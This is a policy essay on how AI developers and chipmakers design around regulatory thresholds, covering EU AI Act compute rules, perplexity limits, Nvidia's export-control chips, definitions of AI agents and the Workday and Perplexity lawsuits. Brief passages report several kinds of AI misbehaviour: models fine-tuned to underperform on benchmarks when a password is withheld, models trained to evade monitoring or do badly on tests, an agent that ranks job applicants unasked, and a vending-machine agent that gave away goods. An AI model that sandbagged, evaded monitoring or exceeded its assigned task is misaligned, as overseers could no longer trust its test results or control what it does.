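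The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will stay outside the rules. A company that crosses the compute threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified version does too, and the company has to notify the Commission and assess the risks. In *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models and should not be "unduly burdened" for small changes.

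The one-third rule leaves a gap just below the 10^25 threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and an independent company buys it and continues training with another 2.9 × 10^24. The first company's model is under the threshold. The second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it probably isn't a provider. The finished model took 1.19 × 10^25 operations, yet neither company has to treat it as posing systemic risk.

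If the second company used 3.1 × 10^24 operations, it would become a provider and would have to count the first company's compute, which would put it over the threshold. Two companies can't avoid the threshold just by agreeing to split the training, because work done on the original provider's behalf counts as the provider's own. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still object if the model's capabilities had changed a lot. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach one-third today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

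### What gaming would look like in the data

If developers were keeping models under a threshold to avoid the law, unusually many models should fall just below it and unusually few just above it. Economists use this "bunching" to detect people who adjust their income to stay in a lower tax band.

Suppose that, without the AI Act, developers would have trained ten models with between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, and ten more with between 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25. If developers trimmed six of the larger training runs to just below 10^25, there would be 16 models in the first group and four in the second. A researcher would also need to check that this pattern didn't appear before the Act or around numbers with no legal effect, such as 2 × 10^25. Otherwise it might have an innocent cause, such as a popular size of chip cluster.

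The data is poor because many developers don't publish their training compute. The 30% error the Commission allows would also hide the pattern. A model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25, a range that covers the whole first group in the example and most of the second.

The Commission has better information about models above the threshold than about those below it, because providers must report their estimates once they know they will cross it. Providers that expect to stay below only have to monitor their own totals, and those totals are the most important data for testing whether models cluster just under the threshold.

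Neither Yew and colleagues nor Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn test their predictions against data on models. McCandlish's statement is weak evidence against gaming of the 10^26 threshold. A developer that wanted to avoid the threshold while giving up as little performance as possible would train to just below it, but many Claude models were reportedly far below. This is more consistent with saving money than with avoiding SB 53.

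### Designation and rebuttal

The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include benchmark results and the number of business users. A distilled model that performed as well as its teacher model would be an obvious candidate for designation.

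Designation by the Commission weakens the incentive to stay just under the threshold but doesn't remove it. A designated provider's extra duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision, so a company below the threshold loses nothing by waiting for the Commission to act. By contrast, a company that crosses the threshold without notifying the Commission has those duties from the moment it crosses and also risks a fine. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

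A provider whose model crosses 10^25 floating-point operations may contest the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't rely on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because these are ways of managing a risk, which the Act requires anyway.

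A model is compared with "the most advanced models" at the time, so the standard rises as the technology improves. A provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations would have a better argument for being excluded now than in 2024. This keeps the category small but, like OpenAI's use of "frontier", it judges a model against its rivals rather than by the harm it could do.

California has no comparable power to designate a model. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess by 1 January 2027 whether the law's definition of a frontier model still reflects the technology. The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's threshold through secondary legislation, without reopening the whole Act.

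### Benchmarks and perplexity

An alternative to a compute threshold is to measure what a model can do. The Commission can add benchmarks to the test for systemic risk, but Yew and colleagues expect developers to choose benchmarks on which their models look unimpressive. They call this "benchmark shopping". A regulator could prevent it by choosing the tests itself. It would be harder to stop a developer from training a model to underperform. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models so that a password controlled how well the models did on a benchmark. Benchmarks also become obsolete when most new models get nearly everything right.

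In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He wanted AI companies to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. The limits would be voluntary and would not serve as a legal definition, although a legislature could use the same measure.

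Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. For each token in a test text, the evaluator records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower loss and perplexity.

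Perplexity reflects efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. If better data lets a developer train an equally good model with a sixth of the compute, training compute falls but the model's perplexity doesn't get worse. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post making a similar point by a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The researcher doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent progress seemed to come from efficiency.

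Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), describes all three.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on a combined measure of capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

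Kaplan's second objection was that loss is easy to game. A company could raise its model's loss without making the model weaker, and at almost no cost, for instance by training on less of the kind of text that appears in the test. Compute is harder to manipulate because a company that wants a lower total has to perform fewer operations or hide some of them, and large training runs leave records of the chips and electricity used.

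The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's further concern that companies could use the time gained by a limit on pretraining to find better ways to train.

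The EU's compute threshold partly avoids the first and third problems, because compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards the total. But it misses the efficiency gains that perplexity would capture, so a company could exploit either measure used on its own. Kaplan suggested tracking loss together with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A regulator would have to test finished models to measure overall capability and the ability to evade monitoring, and a developer could train a model to do badly on those tests.

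## Chips designed to sit below export limits

The best-documented case of designing to a numerical limit in AI policy involves chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run AI models, and Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, has repeatedly designed products that fall just outside the restrictions. The limits and the chips' specifications are public, so anyone can work out how close each chip came to the limits and what Nvidia reduced to stay outside them. There is little evidence so far that developers similarly keep AI models just under a compute threshold.

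### October 2022: the A800 and H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the export restrictions. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800, and its interconnect, the links through which chips exchange data, could move at least 600 gigabytes per second. BIS expected to refuse most licence applications.

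Interconnect matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that have to keep sharing their results. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it with a chip that met only one.

Nvidia's A100 met both export-control thresholds. In November 2022 the company confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers an alternative, the A800, which transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the A100's 600. According to Euronews (2022), Nvidia said the A800 "meets the U.S. Government's clear test" and could not be programmed to go faster, which was necessary because the rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher speed. Nvidia also made a version of its newer H100 with a reduced transfer speed, called the H800.

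Fortune (2023) described Nvidia's A800 as a cleverly modified chip with a new label. About $400 million of Nvidia's sales in one quarter were at stake, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*. One Chinese server maker was soon selling the A800 in a product it had previously promoted with the A100.

The A800 had the same arithmetic performance as the A100 but a third less interconnect speed. A customer running a model small enough to fit on one chip would notice no difference. The effect on training was less clear. An analyst quoted by ETCentric called the slower links a significant downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips, but a year later BIS concluded that some chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. BIS had an interest in justifying a wider rule, but it also had intelligence reports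 and a year of experience that the analyst lacked. By BIS's account, the A800 and H800 were arbitrage in the full sense, because they did much the same job as the chips they replaced.

### October 2023: performance and density

BIS (2023) dropped the interconnect test, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies as the one Nvidia had designed around. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put two measures in its place:

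total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

TPP is a more clearly defined version of the old performance score. Companies had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning. A maker that counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation would have halved its score. For TPP, BIS specified that they count as two. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest TPP.

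BIS added the density measure to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a maker cuts a chip with a TPP of 5,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres in half. Each half has a TPP of 2,500, well under 4,800, but its density is still 6.25. To lower the density, the maker has to get less performance out of the same area of silicon, which makes each unit of computing more expensive.

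For chips sold to data centres, the two measures combine as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | What an exporter to China needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, which BIS will probably refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence, which BIS will probably refuse |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | To notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | To notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection |
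| Anything lower | | Nothing under this control |

Chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density. BIS added this exemption to avoid restricting more and more consumer products as they improved.

The new rule covered the A800 and H800 at once. Nvidia responded with three more data-centre chips, the H20, L20 and L2, and TechSpot's *US government warns Nvidia against circumventing China export restriction by redesigning chips* also reported rumours of a gaming card, the RTX 4090D, which Nvidia then released. The published specifications show how the A800, H20 and 4090D compare with the limits:

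| | A800 | H20 | RTX 4090D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | 312 | 148 | About 294 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 2,368 | About 4,700 |
| Area in square millimetres | 826 | 814 | About 609 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| Result | Needs a licence | Outside the limits | Outside the limits as a gaming card |

The H20's TPP is 32 points, or just over 1%, below the lowest threshold that applies at its performance density. That small a gap is hard to explain unless Nvidia designed the chip to stay under the threshold.

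The export status of Nvidia's RTX 4090D depends on the use Nvidia markets it for. The original RTX 4090 had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300, so exporters had to notify BIS before sending it to China. For the 4090D, Nvidia cut computing performance by about 11%, which brought the TPP below 4,800 and qualified the card for the consumer chip exemption. If Nvidia sold the same card for data centres, its performance density would put it in the most restricted group. BIS considers a chip's design as well as its marketing, but a Chinese buyer can still put a gaming card in a server.

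### What the H20 gave up

Nvidia cut the H20's performance far more than the A800's. The H20 uses the same silicon as the H100 but has only about 15% of its arithmetic speed, which training depends on heavily. Ten thousand H100s running at half their top speed could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in about 15 days, while the same number of H20s would need more than three months.

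For some of the everyday work of running finished AI models, the H20, which Nvidia made for China, was at least as good as the H100, which China couldn't buy. To write each token, a chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory, and for a single user this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H100 about 3,350. If a model's 70 billion parameters take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can write at most 57 tokens per second and the H100 at most 48. The H100 is still better at reading long prompts and serving many users at once, because both need more arithmetic.

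Neither total processing performance (TPP) nor performance density measures memory speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in 2023 that it wanted to control chips useful for training advanced AI, and Nvidia made a real concession to that aim with the H20, which is much weaker than the H100 for training. But BIS paid little attention in the rule to running models, which depends heavily on memory speed, and Nvidia kept the H20's memory fast.

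The 4090D was cut back much less. It was only about 10% slower than the 4090 at arithmetic and had the same memory. Neither card has the fast links that large training clusters need, so the slowdown made little difference to either kind of work.

### "The very next day"

On 2 December 2023, less than seven weeks after BIS announced the new limits, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo singled out Nvidia at a defence conference in California, according to *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023). She said that if a company redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" and the chip still let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

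Raimondo conceded that export controls had traditionally worked by setting a specification and letting companies sell what fell below it. She wanted to supplement that rule with what Kaplow would call a standard. According to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* (2023), she wanted government engineers to talk continuously with the companies' engineers and tell them which capabilities the government meant to deny China.

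Nvidia replied that it was talking to the government and, "following the government's clear guidelines", working to offer compliant products. The head of Cerebras, a rival chip company, had called Nvidia's conduct "un-American". But BIS had given Nvidia's position some support in the October 2023 rule, where it told companies that compliance programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written" and that it wanted controls focused enough to leave civilian trade alone. A company that reads a published limit and sells a product below it is behaving as expected under such a system. Raimondo was in effect objecting to where the limit was set, which her department was responsible for changing.

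Her department was slow to do so. BIS had taken about a year to respond to the A800, and the H20 stayed outside the licence requirement for well over a year after her speech. She blamed BIS's budget, which she told the conference was $200 million, "like the cost of a few fighter jets". Revising limits quickly takes engineers who can assess each new chip.

### A licence requirement, then a reversal

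In April 2025, under a new administration, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. The new requirement covered features that Nvidia had kept when it designed the H20 to fall below earlier export limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July, it announced that the government had assured it that licences would be granted.

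A rule in the Federal Register (2026) went much further in January 2026. BIS had presumed it would refuse licences for powerful chips, but it would now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, naming Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. A Chinese customer that could get a licensed H200 had little reason to want a chip designed for the old limits.

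Although this loosened the controls, BIS set conditions that make redesign harder. The policy applies only to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a company can't design a new one to qualify. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, which rules out a product made only for China. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, whereas under the 2022 and 2023 rules BIS assumed that the highest figure in the maker's own manual or brochure was correct.

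### What a second measure buys

A rule with a single threshold is easy to design around because engineers know exactly what to reduce. The 2022 rule had two thresholds but was no harder to avoid, because a chip that fell below either one was exempt. Nvidia reduced connection speed, which was the easier change. In 2023 BIS made performance and performance density (performance per unit of chip area) separate grounds for control, so shrinking a chip to lower its performance would not lower its density. Nvidia could still redesign its chips to avoid the controls, but to sell a data-centre chip freely it had to give up about 85% of the H100's arithmetic performance, when a slower connection had been enough a year earlier.

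CSET notes that the 2023 limits also covered many more chips, including fast gaming cards and weaker data-centre chips, not just those needed to train the most advanced models. A small, efficient chip can exceed the density limit with a third of the performance that BIS had originally worried about.

Fast revision also causes problems, as it did when Nvidia was left with unsold H20s. Designing a chip and booking factory time take far longer than a day, so a company can't plan for a limit that it expects to change at any moment. Some companies asked BIS for longer notice of new rules, and BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Both were right. Slow revision had the effect BIS feared from long notice, because it gave Chinese buyers about a year to order A800s.

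### Renting the chip instead of buying it

None of these limits stopped a Chinese company from using restricted chips in someone else's data centre. It could rent H100s in a third country and use them over the internet at full speed, without anyone shipping one to China. In October 2023, BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad and buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, and it asked for comments on how to regulate cloud providers.

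The licence requirement for chip purchases already depended on the buyer's headquarters as well as the destination, and BIS (2026) reminded exporters of this in guidance in May. A rule on remote access followed in November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop anyone from using data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer restricted chips anywhere in the world if it knows a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Computing power is significant if it exceeds a combined TPP of 12 million, or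 about 760 H100s.

The control therefore covers what people do with a chip after it ships. If a data centre in Brazil buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese lab, the change of use can itself require a licence, even if the data centre's current owner had no part in the original sale. A chip built into a foreign-made server is still covered.

There is still a numerical limit to design around, but it applies to data centres. To stop operators from splitting one large site into several small ones, BIS counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources and balance work as a single whole. An operator could still run truly separate sites, each with fewer than 760 H100s for Chinese customers. That would make it harder to train a large model across them, which is presumably what BIS wants, but it would matter much less to a company that only needs to run finished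 models. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

The rule also depends on what the seller knows, and a chip distributor may know little about who will rent its customer's servers two years later. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking comments until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be among the main points of dispute.

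## Agents: whose agent, and how autonomous

A company that sells an AI agent knows much less about what its product will do than a chipmaker knows about the speed of a chip it ships, because the customer sets a goal and the software works out the steps.

Engineers use "agent" to mean software that plans and acts with some independence, such as a program that books a whole trip after one instruction. Lawyers use it to mean a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf, as an estate agent does for a seller. Either meaning can decide whether a law applies. A developer can say that its software isn't very independent, and a vendor can say that it only supplies a tool and that the customer is acting.

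### No category for agents in the AI Act

The AI Act has no separate rules for agents because the Commission proposed it in 2021, before companies used them widely. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) work out how the Act's general definitions apply to agents. Most agents are AI systems and contain a general-purpose model, but whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose.

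Suppose a company sells an office agent that can read email, search the web and fill in forms. A manager uses it to book a flight, then tells it to fill a warehouse vacancy. The agent collects the applications, ranks them and invites the top five applicants to interviews. Ranking applicants is a listed use, but the provider never mentioned recruitment, and the agent chose to rank them without being asked.

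Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents are so adaptable that their uses are hard to determine in advance. They welcome the Commission's draft guidance on how a provider can exclude high-risk uses. However, an exclusion written for people may not stop the software. If the manual forbids using an agent for recruitment but the agent ranks applicants anyway while pursuing a wider goal, nobody has chosen the forbidden use.

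Agents can also stray far from a purpose that people have clearly stated. When Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, with instructions to make a profit, it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

A customer that sets up a general agent to screen job applicants takes on the provider's duties, just as a school does when it uses a general chatbot to grade essays. Under the amended Act, the original provider must help by supplying technical documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. It doesn't have to help if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for a high-risk use. A clear exclusion can leave the customer to meet the high-risk duties without that help, even though it knows far less about the software than the provider does.

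Several agents may also share one job. One could collect CVs, a second compare them with the advertisement, and a third write to the candidates the second picked. The European Commission would judge them together, like the CV company's two modules, if their "linked actions" jointly serve an intended high-risk purpose. Because the purpose must be intended, the rule covers a company that builds the chain of agents for recruitment, but it may not cover a general office agent that assembles the same chain by itself.

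### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes classifying agents by how independently they work, using five levels, each named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans the work | Controls everything |
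| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it is stuck or needs permission | Can approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything | Can only switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's abilities. In their example, a user asks for an explanation of generative AI's effect on the American economy, and the same model with the same tools could handle the request at every level of autonomy. At Level 1, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search terms. At Level 5, the agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis and charts.

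If a law reserved its strictest duties for Level 5 agents, a developer could avoid them by adding an approval step, just as a carmaker can stay at Level 2 of the driving levels by requiring the driver to watch the road. An agent that sends 240 payments to a company's suppliers without asking anyone is at Level 5. Showing an accountant a button marked "Approve all" first would put it at Level 4, though the same 240 payments would probably go out.

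Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can earn money alone and one that needs "a simple approval" to do so pose similar risks, and they ask how developers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". Their levels also have to work for teams of agents, so the "user" can be another AI. If legislators copied these definitions, a literal reading would let a developer move its payment agent down to Level 4 by having a second agent approve the payments.

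Their proposal improves on the driving levels in one way, because developers would not classify their own products. An independent body would test each agent and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which the agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Adding a tool could invalidate the certificate. The agent first takes the test without human help, then gets more help in each round until it passes. If the pass mark is 90%, an agent that completes 70% of the tasks alone and 95% when someone can approve its actions is at Level 4.

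However, an agent that always waits for approval will fail the first round no matter how capable it is, so adding the approval button still lowers its level. The test measures how much involvement an agent needs, which is little evidence of whether a busy accountant will check 240 payments before approving them.

Even the names of the levels vary. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, includes a scale that calls the AI a "consultant" at Level 2 and a "collaborator" at Level 3, the reverse of the order in the table. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which helps companies sort their own agents by risk, adopts the five user roles and cites the driving levels as evidence that regulation can be based on such scales. California's trouble with Level 2 of the driving scale weakens that evidence.

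A legal test could also depend on what an agent can do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes who approves an action from whether anyone can undo it. An accountant's approval doesn't make a bank transfer easier to reverse. If a law covered agents that can move money, the supplier-payment company could leave the category only by cutting off its agent's access to the bank account, which would also remove the risk.

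### Workday and the employers' agent

The legal meaning of "agent" is central to a lawsuit against Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. Some rejections arrived within an hour of his application, outside business hours. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

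The federal laws Mobley relied on cover employers, employment agencies and employers' agents, but not software companies as such. Workday argued that it was a software provider that helped its customers screen applicants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* This is a fair description of its business, and nothing suggests that Workday adopted it to escape these laws. But if that description had been enough to exempt Workday, Mobley would have had to sue each employer separately over what he says is the same software.

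Judge Rita Lin dismissed Derek Mobley's first complaint against Workday in January 2024 but let him revise it. In July 2024 she ruled that he could not sue Workday as an employment agency, and she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She let his claim that Workday's hiring software had a discriminatory effect proceed, on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent.

Workday had objected that this theory would make the narrower category of employment agency superfluous. Lin disagreed because agents and employment agencies have different duties, as Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains. An employment agency breaks the law if it refuses, on prohibited grounds, to refer people to employers. An agent that takes over part of an employer's hiring can be liable under the rules on hiring and firing that apply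 to employers.

Lin's test was whether the employers had delegated responsibility. The law firm Seyfarth reports that she did not consider spreadsheets and email systems agents, because nobody has "delegated responsibility" to them. An employer that sorts workers by birth date in a spreadsheet and filters out everyone over 40 makes that decision itself. Workday's tools allegedly rejected some candidates and recommended others, work that employers traditionally do. It made no difference to Lin that software did this work instead of a recruiter.

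At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Lin did not find that Workday had discriminated or was anyone's agent.

Workday's best remaining argument on agency may be that employers don't control it. An agent normally works under the control of the person it acts for, and employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them in operation. Chang, in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that employers keep enough control because they can reconfigure the features, overrule a result or cancel the contract. This argument is rather broad, since a customer can cancel almost any software subscription. Workday differs from an email provider in the task that employers delegated to it. Chang is more convincing in arguing that a contract calling the vendor an "independent contractor" doesn't settle the question, because courts applying the common law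 of agency look at the actual relationship.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join Mobley's age discrimination claim. Workday then tried to keep HiredScore, a product line it had acquired in 2024, out of the case, arguing that it was "a separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform". Lin included it but postponed deciding whether its algorithms were materially different. Workday could exclude a customer only by showing that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never used the AI features to score or screen candidates.

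In January 2026 the company also argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that merely have a discriminatory effect, according to HR Dive. In June Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law, Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report. California's own rules have included a similar test since October 2025. They define an employer's agent to include anyone who exercises "a function traditionally exercised by the employer" on its behalf, including through an automated system.

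More than 15,000 people have now joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to reject proposed nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday again called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also argued that two companies had built the three disputed features, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

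The point about configuration matters because, if liability depends on what each employer delegated, it could differ among the more than 11,500 organisations that use Workday's software. Developers can't easily avoid a test based on delegation by relabelling a product, but such a test can also make it hard for thousands of applicants to sue together.

### Perplexity and the user's browser

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of what the user sees and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's own browser then communicates with the shop. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes this design in detail because the case depended on it.

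Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

The dispute was over whether the user or Perplexity was visiting Amazon's site. If the assistant is just a tool the user shops with, the user's permission to enter the account covers it. Amazon argued that Perplexity was the visitor and needed Amazon's permission as well. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney agreed that Amazon had strong evidence for this and temporarily barred the assistant from the site. She found that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary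 injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court lifted the ban. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read that word to mean a person. The assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers had never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the user was the one who accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

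Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, so Perplexity's assistant may keep shopping on Amazon while the case continues in the lower court (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The judges limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" and the facts of the case. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, and they noted that Amazon can still restrict its customers through its terms of service. Perplexity's win could therefore shift legal risk from the company to its users. Amazon might sue a shopper for breach of contract, though suing its own customers would be an unattractive way to keep out a rival's software.

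### What each company would have to change

Workday and Perplexity both argued, in effect, that they supplied a tool and someone else acted. The argument has worked better for Perplexity so far, largely because the laws involved have different tests. Lin looked at the job that employers had given Workday, because anti-discrimination law covers an employer's agents. The anti-hacking law covers whoever accesses a computer, so the appeals judges looked at which machine had contacted Amazon.

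Some of those questions are easier to design around than others. The CV company would still be screening applicants for employers if it changed its name, sold its ranking feature under another brand or rebuilt it on a new model, so it would have to stop that work to avoid Lin's test. A shopping-agent developer has an easier route, because its agent can send requests through the customer's browser instead of the developer's servers and still make the same purchase from the same account. Ropes & Gray advises AI companies to consider this when they design products, since a court may rule differently on an agent that contacts a shop directly.

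The appeals court drew this distinction because lawmakers wrote the statute against people who break into computers, and a shopper who uses software to enter her own account does not much resemble one. But the distinction may not hold as agents need less direction. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman says that the ruling invites courts to examine what a provider does to help its users, and that past some "undefined and currently invisible line", the provider would become the one legally responsible for the access.

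Lin's test is also unclear for products that recommend candidates but leave rejections to a recruiter. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never overrule the software, but not if they use its advice as one input among several. On that view, the CV company's confirm button would help the company only if recruiters sometimes declined to press it. Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, has a product that only makes recommendations. The applicants who sued it in January 2026 avoided the question by using consumer reporting laws, which don't require them to prove that Eightfold was an employer's agent.

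## Shaping the definition before the law is final

Workday has told a federal court that its customers, not its software, make hiring decisions. In 2023, the year Derek Mobley sued the company, it was also urging state lawmakers to write a similar distinction into their AI bills. If a legislature does so, the law doesn't cover the product, and the company has less to argue about in court.

### Why a draft is the cheapest place to leave a category

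If lawmakers narrow a definition before the law is final, a firm can keep its current and future products outside the law without changing them. Once the definition is final, the firm has to work around it product by product. It may have to redesign software, rewrite manuals and retrain sales staff, then wait to see whether a regulator accepts the result. Under the AI Act, a provider that misclassifies a system to circumvent the rules also risks a fine, even if it complies later. A narrower definition avoids that risk, and it gives courts that look for a law's purpose little reason to object, because lawmakers chose to leave the product out.

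The scope of a category can also matter more to an industry than the duties attached to it. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, Ben Mueller, an analyst who had estimated the AI Act's cost, said the argument over his figures was mainly about what share of systems would count as high-risk.

Lobbying has drawbacks for a firm. Lawmakers may ignore it, rivals benefit without lobbying themselves, and the firm's requests often become public. But lobbying is lawful and can improve a law, since companies know what their products do and may spot a definition that covers too much, as the EU's 2021 definition of AI did.

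A researcher can trace this kind of influence by comparing successive drafts and checking what firms asked for between them. A change that a firm wanted is weak evidence by itself, because other groups may have asked for the same thing or officials may have reached the idea themselves. Wording copied from the firm's request is better evidence, and an official's own explanation of the change is usually better still.

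### OpenAI and the high-risk category

In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels. According to the Commission's record, the employees were worried that general-purpose AI would count as high-risk. In September the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper, which Perrigo (2023) made public in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself", though customers could use it in high-risk ways.

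| What OpenAI wanted | Text before | Text after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose AI not to be high-risk by default | Earlier drafts suggested that it was inherently high-risk | The 2024 Act classifies systems mainly by intended use and gives general-purpose models separate duties |
| No high-risk label for realistic content | An amendment covered text or images that could "falsely appear" human-made | The European Parliament left it out in June 2023, and the Act relies mainly on transparency rules |
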